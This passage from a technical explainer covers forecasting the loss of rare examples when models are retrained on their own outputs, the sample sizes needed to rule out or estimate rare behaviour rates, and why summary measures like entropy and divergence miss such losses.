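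2. Build training sets from these outputs with a chosen number of rare examples. Train a new model on each set, and record how often it produces rare examples and whether it falls below the failure threshold.
3. For each of these models, calculate the exact probability of every possible number of rare examples in the next training set. That number is the sum of three independent counts, from the fresh real data, the unaltered synthetic data and the synthetic data with added noise.
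4. Average these probabilities to get a table of the chances of moving from any count to any other. Apply the table once for each round, then use the failure rates from step 2 to get the final risk.
5. Fix the forecasts, and only then run complete six-round chains to test them.

The third step uses exact counts because a bell curve fits small numbers badly. The curve gives some probability to fractional and negative counts, and it gives the wrong chance of zero. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on an idealised learner with a known rule, across 2,178 settings. The exact calculation differed from the simulated risk by 0.49 percentage points on average, and the bell curve by 1.85. The exact forecast was inside the simulation's 95% interval in 2,061 settings, and the bell curve's forecast in 927.

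They then tested ten trained learners on points in a plane. For nine of them, the average error was between 2.60 and 5.69 percentage points. Ignoring how the added noise affects the learner's response raised these errors to between 9.45 and 23.50 points.

The forecast was off by an average of 16.38 points for the tenth learner, a diffusion model with the standard DDIM sampler, which adds no randomness after the initial noise. The model produced more points far from the real data in each round, and by the sixth, 47.4% of the points on the rare side were outliers. The same number of rare examples therefore led to a worse model in later rounds, but the forecast used one table for all rounds. Stopping the sampling early reduced the outliers to 12.5% and the error to 4.91 points.

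Zhang and colleagues looked for a warning sign of this failure. Between rounds three and five, the share of rare points that were typical fell by about 18% with the standard DDIM sampler, and by 7% or less with the other learners. They chose the check's thresholds after seeing the results for five learners, then applied them to the other five before validation. None of those five had a large error, but only two of the four classified as stable met every accuracy criterion. The check can catch gross drift, but it requires running several generations, which the forecast was meant to avoid.

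The results on pictures of T-shirts and bags can be compared directly with plain copying. The last column gives the values expected if each generator reproduced the proportions in its training set, apart from the measured effect of the added noise.

| Real images among the 128 | Noise | Observed failures | Forecast from single generations | Forecast from plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
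| 72 | None | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | 0.75 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | 0.75 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

Plain copying underestimated the risk in every setting, by roughly 40% to 60%. Its average error was 10.78 points, compared with 3.14 for the calibrated forecast. But the calibration applies only to the loop that produced it. When Zhang and colleagues used measurements from noise-free training to forecast the third row, they predicted 8.8% failures instead of 35.4%.

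The method needs fewer fits than running full chains, but still thousands. In tests without noise, it had an average error of 3.96 points using 5,694 single-generation fits, while interpolating between complete chains had an error of 6.36 points using 18,816 fits. Thousands of fits are feasible for a small image generator, but nobody could retrain a large language model that many times for one forecast. A developer who can train ten or twenty successors could estimate an average shift and a rough effective size, but not a full table of responses.

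Accuracy also depends on what is counted. When the common and rare clusters were far apart, counting all rare points gave errors of up to 8.1 points. Also counting the typical points, and those closest to the centre of the rare cluster, reduced the largest error to 3.1.

### How many outputs it takes to rule out a behaviour

Checking a forecast means measuring the behaviour's rate in the final model, but finding no cases does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent outputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on q of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. After 1,000 outputs without a case, the rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs without a case.

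Measuring a low rate takes more outputs than ruling one out. The relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of observed cases of the behaviour, so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100 cases, or a million outputs if the rate is one in 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that reliably estimating a rate near one in 100,000 takes around a million samples. That many samples would yield only about ten cases and a relative error of about 32%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats direct sampling as infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

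Grader errors also limit which losses can be detected. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one ordinary output in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 false positives. A behaviour with a true rate of one in 10,000 adds only about three real cases, so its disappearance would be hard to distinguish from chance variation in the false positives unless someone read the flagged outputs.

Liu and colleagues reduce the computation needed with a form of rare-event splitting. The model writes many texts in parallel. At set points, the method sorts the unfinished texts into bins, using the model's internal activity to estimate which ones may lead to the behaviour, and gives each bin about the same number of continuations. Suppose one of ten bins holds ten of 1,000 unfinished stories, which look hostile and together carry 1% of the total weight. The method resamples these ten stories into 100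 copies, each with a weight of 0.01%. If five copies turn toxic, they add 0.05 percentage points to the estimated rate.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how the developer chooses the bins, because resampling preserves the total weight in each bin. But if the bins do not separate promising texts from the rest, a single run can easily miss the behaviour and return zero. The method also works on one prompt at a time, so it does not help find the prompts that trigger a behaviour.

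In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the variation between prompts. For each prompt in a small test set, they calculate the probability of the unwanted behaviour, even if it never appears in a sample. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest one among many more prompts. With test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can change it considerably.

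One of their shortcuts is useful for comparing generations. A model can compute the probability of a given text in a single pass, so without sampling from either model, a developer could see that the probability of a particular answer had fallen from one in 10,000 to one in ten million. However, the successor may show the same behaviour in different words, which the probability of one fixed text would not reveal.

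### What each measure misses

Entropy, the number of surviving kinds of output and divergence from the original distribution all summarise the whole set of outputs. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 39.9% and a rare answer R 0.1%. The table shows three possible changes. In the first two, the shares of the other answers adjust in proportion. Entropy and divergence are calculated with natural logarithms.

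| Change | Entropy | Kinds with positive probability | Divergence from the original | Expected cases of R in 30,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R falls to one in a billion | −0.007 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.00003 |
| R rises to 1% | +0.042 | 3 | 0.007 | 300 |
| A falls to 50%, B rises to 49.9% | +0.020 | 3 | 0.020 | 30 |

Only the last column shows that R has almost disappeared. The entropy barely changes, and a small shift between A and B could hide that change completely. The number of kinds stays at three throughout, which is the weakness that led Gilestro to use divergence instead for smoothing learners. But the divergence is larger when A loses ten percentage points to B than when R almost disappears.

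A direct test covers only the behaviours the developer thought to list and the prompts they thought to try. It can also pass a model whose rare examples have become less typical, as when Zhang and colleagues' classifier kept detecting bags while typical ones became scarce. A stricter definition of the behaviour catches this change but leaves fewer cases to count.

For behaviours that nobody has listed, the developer can compare the probabilities that the old and new models give each real text held back from training. The divergence averages these differences, which hides rare losses, but sorting the texts by how far their probability fell would put the worst cases at the top. The developer would still need tens of thousands of held-back texts for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 texts to have a good chance of appearing in the list.
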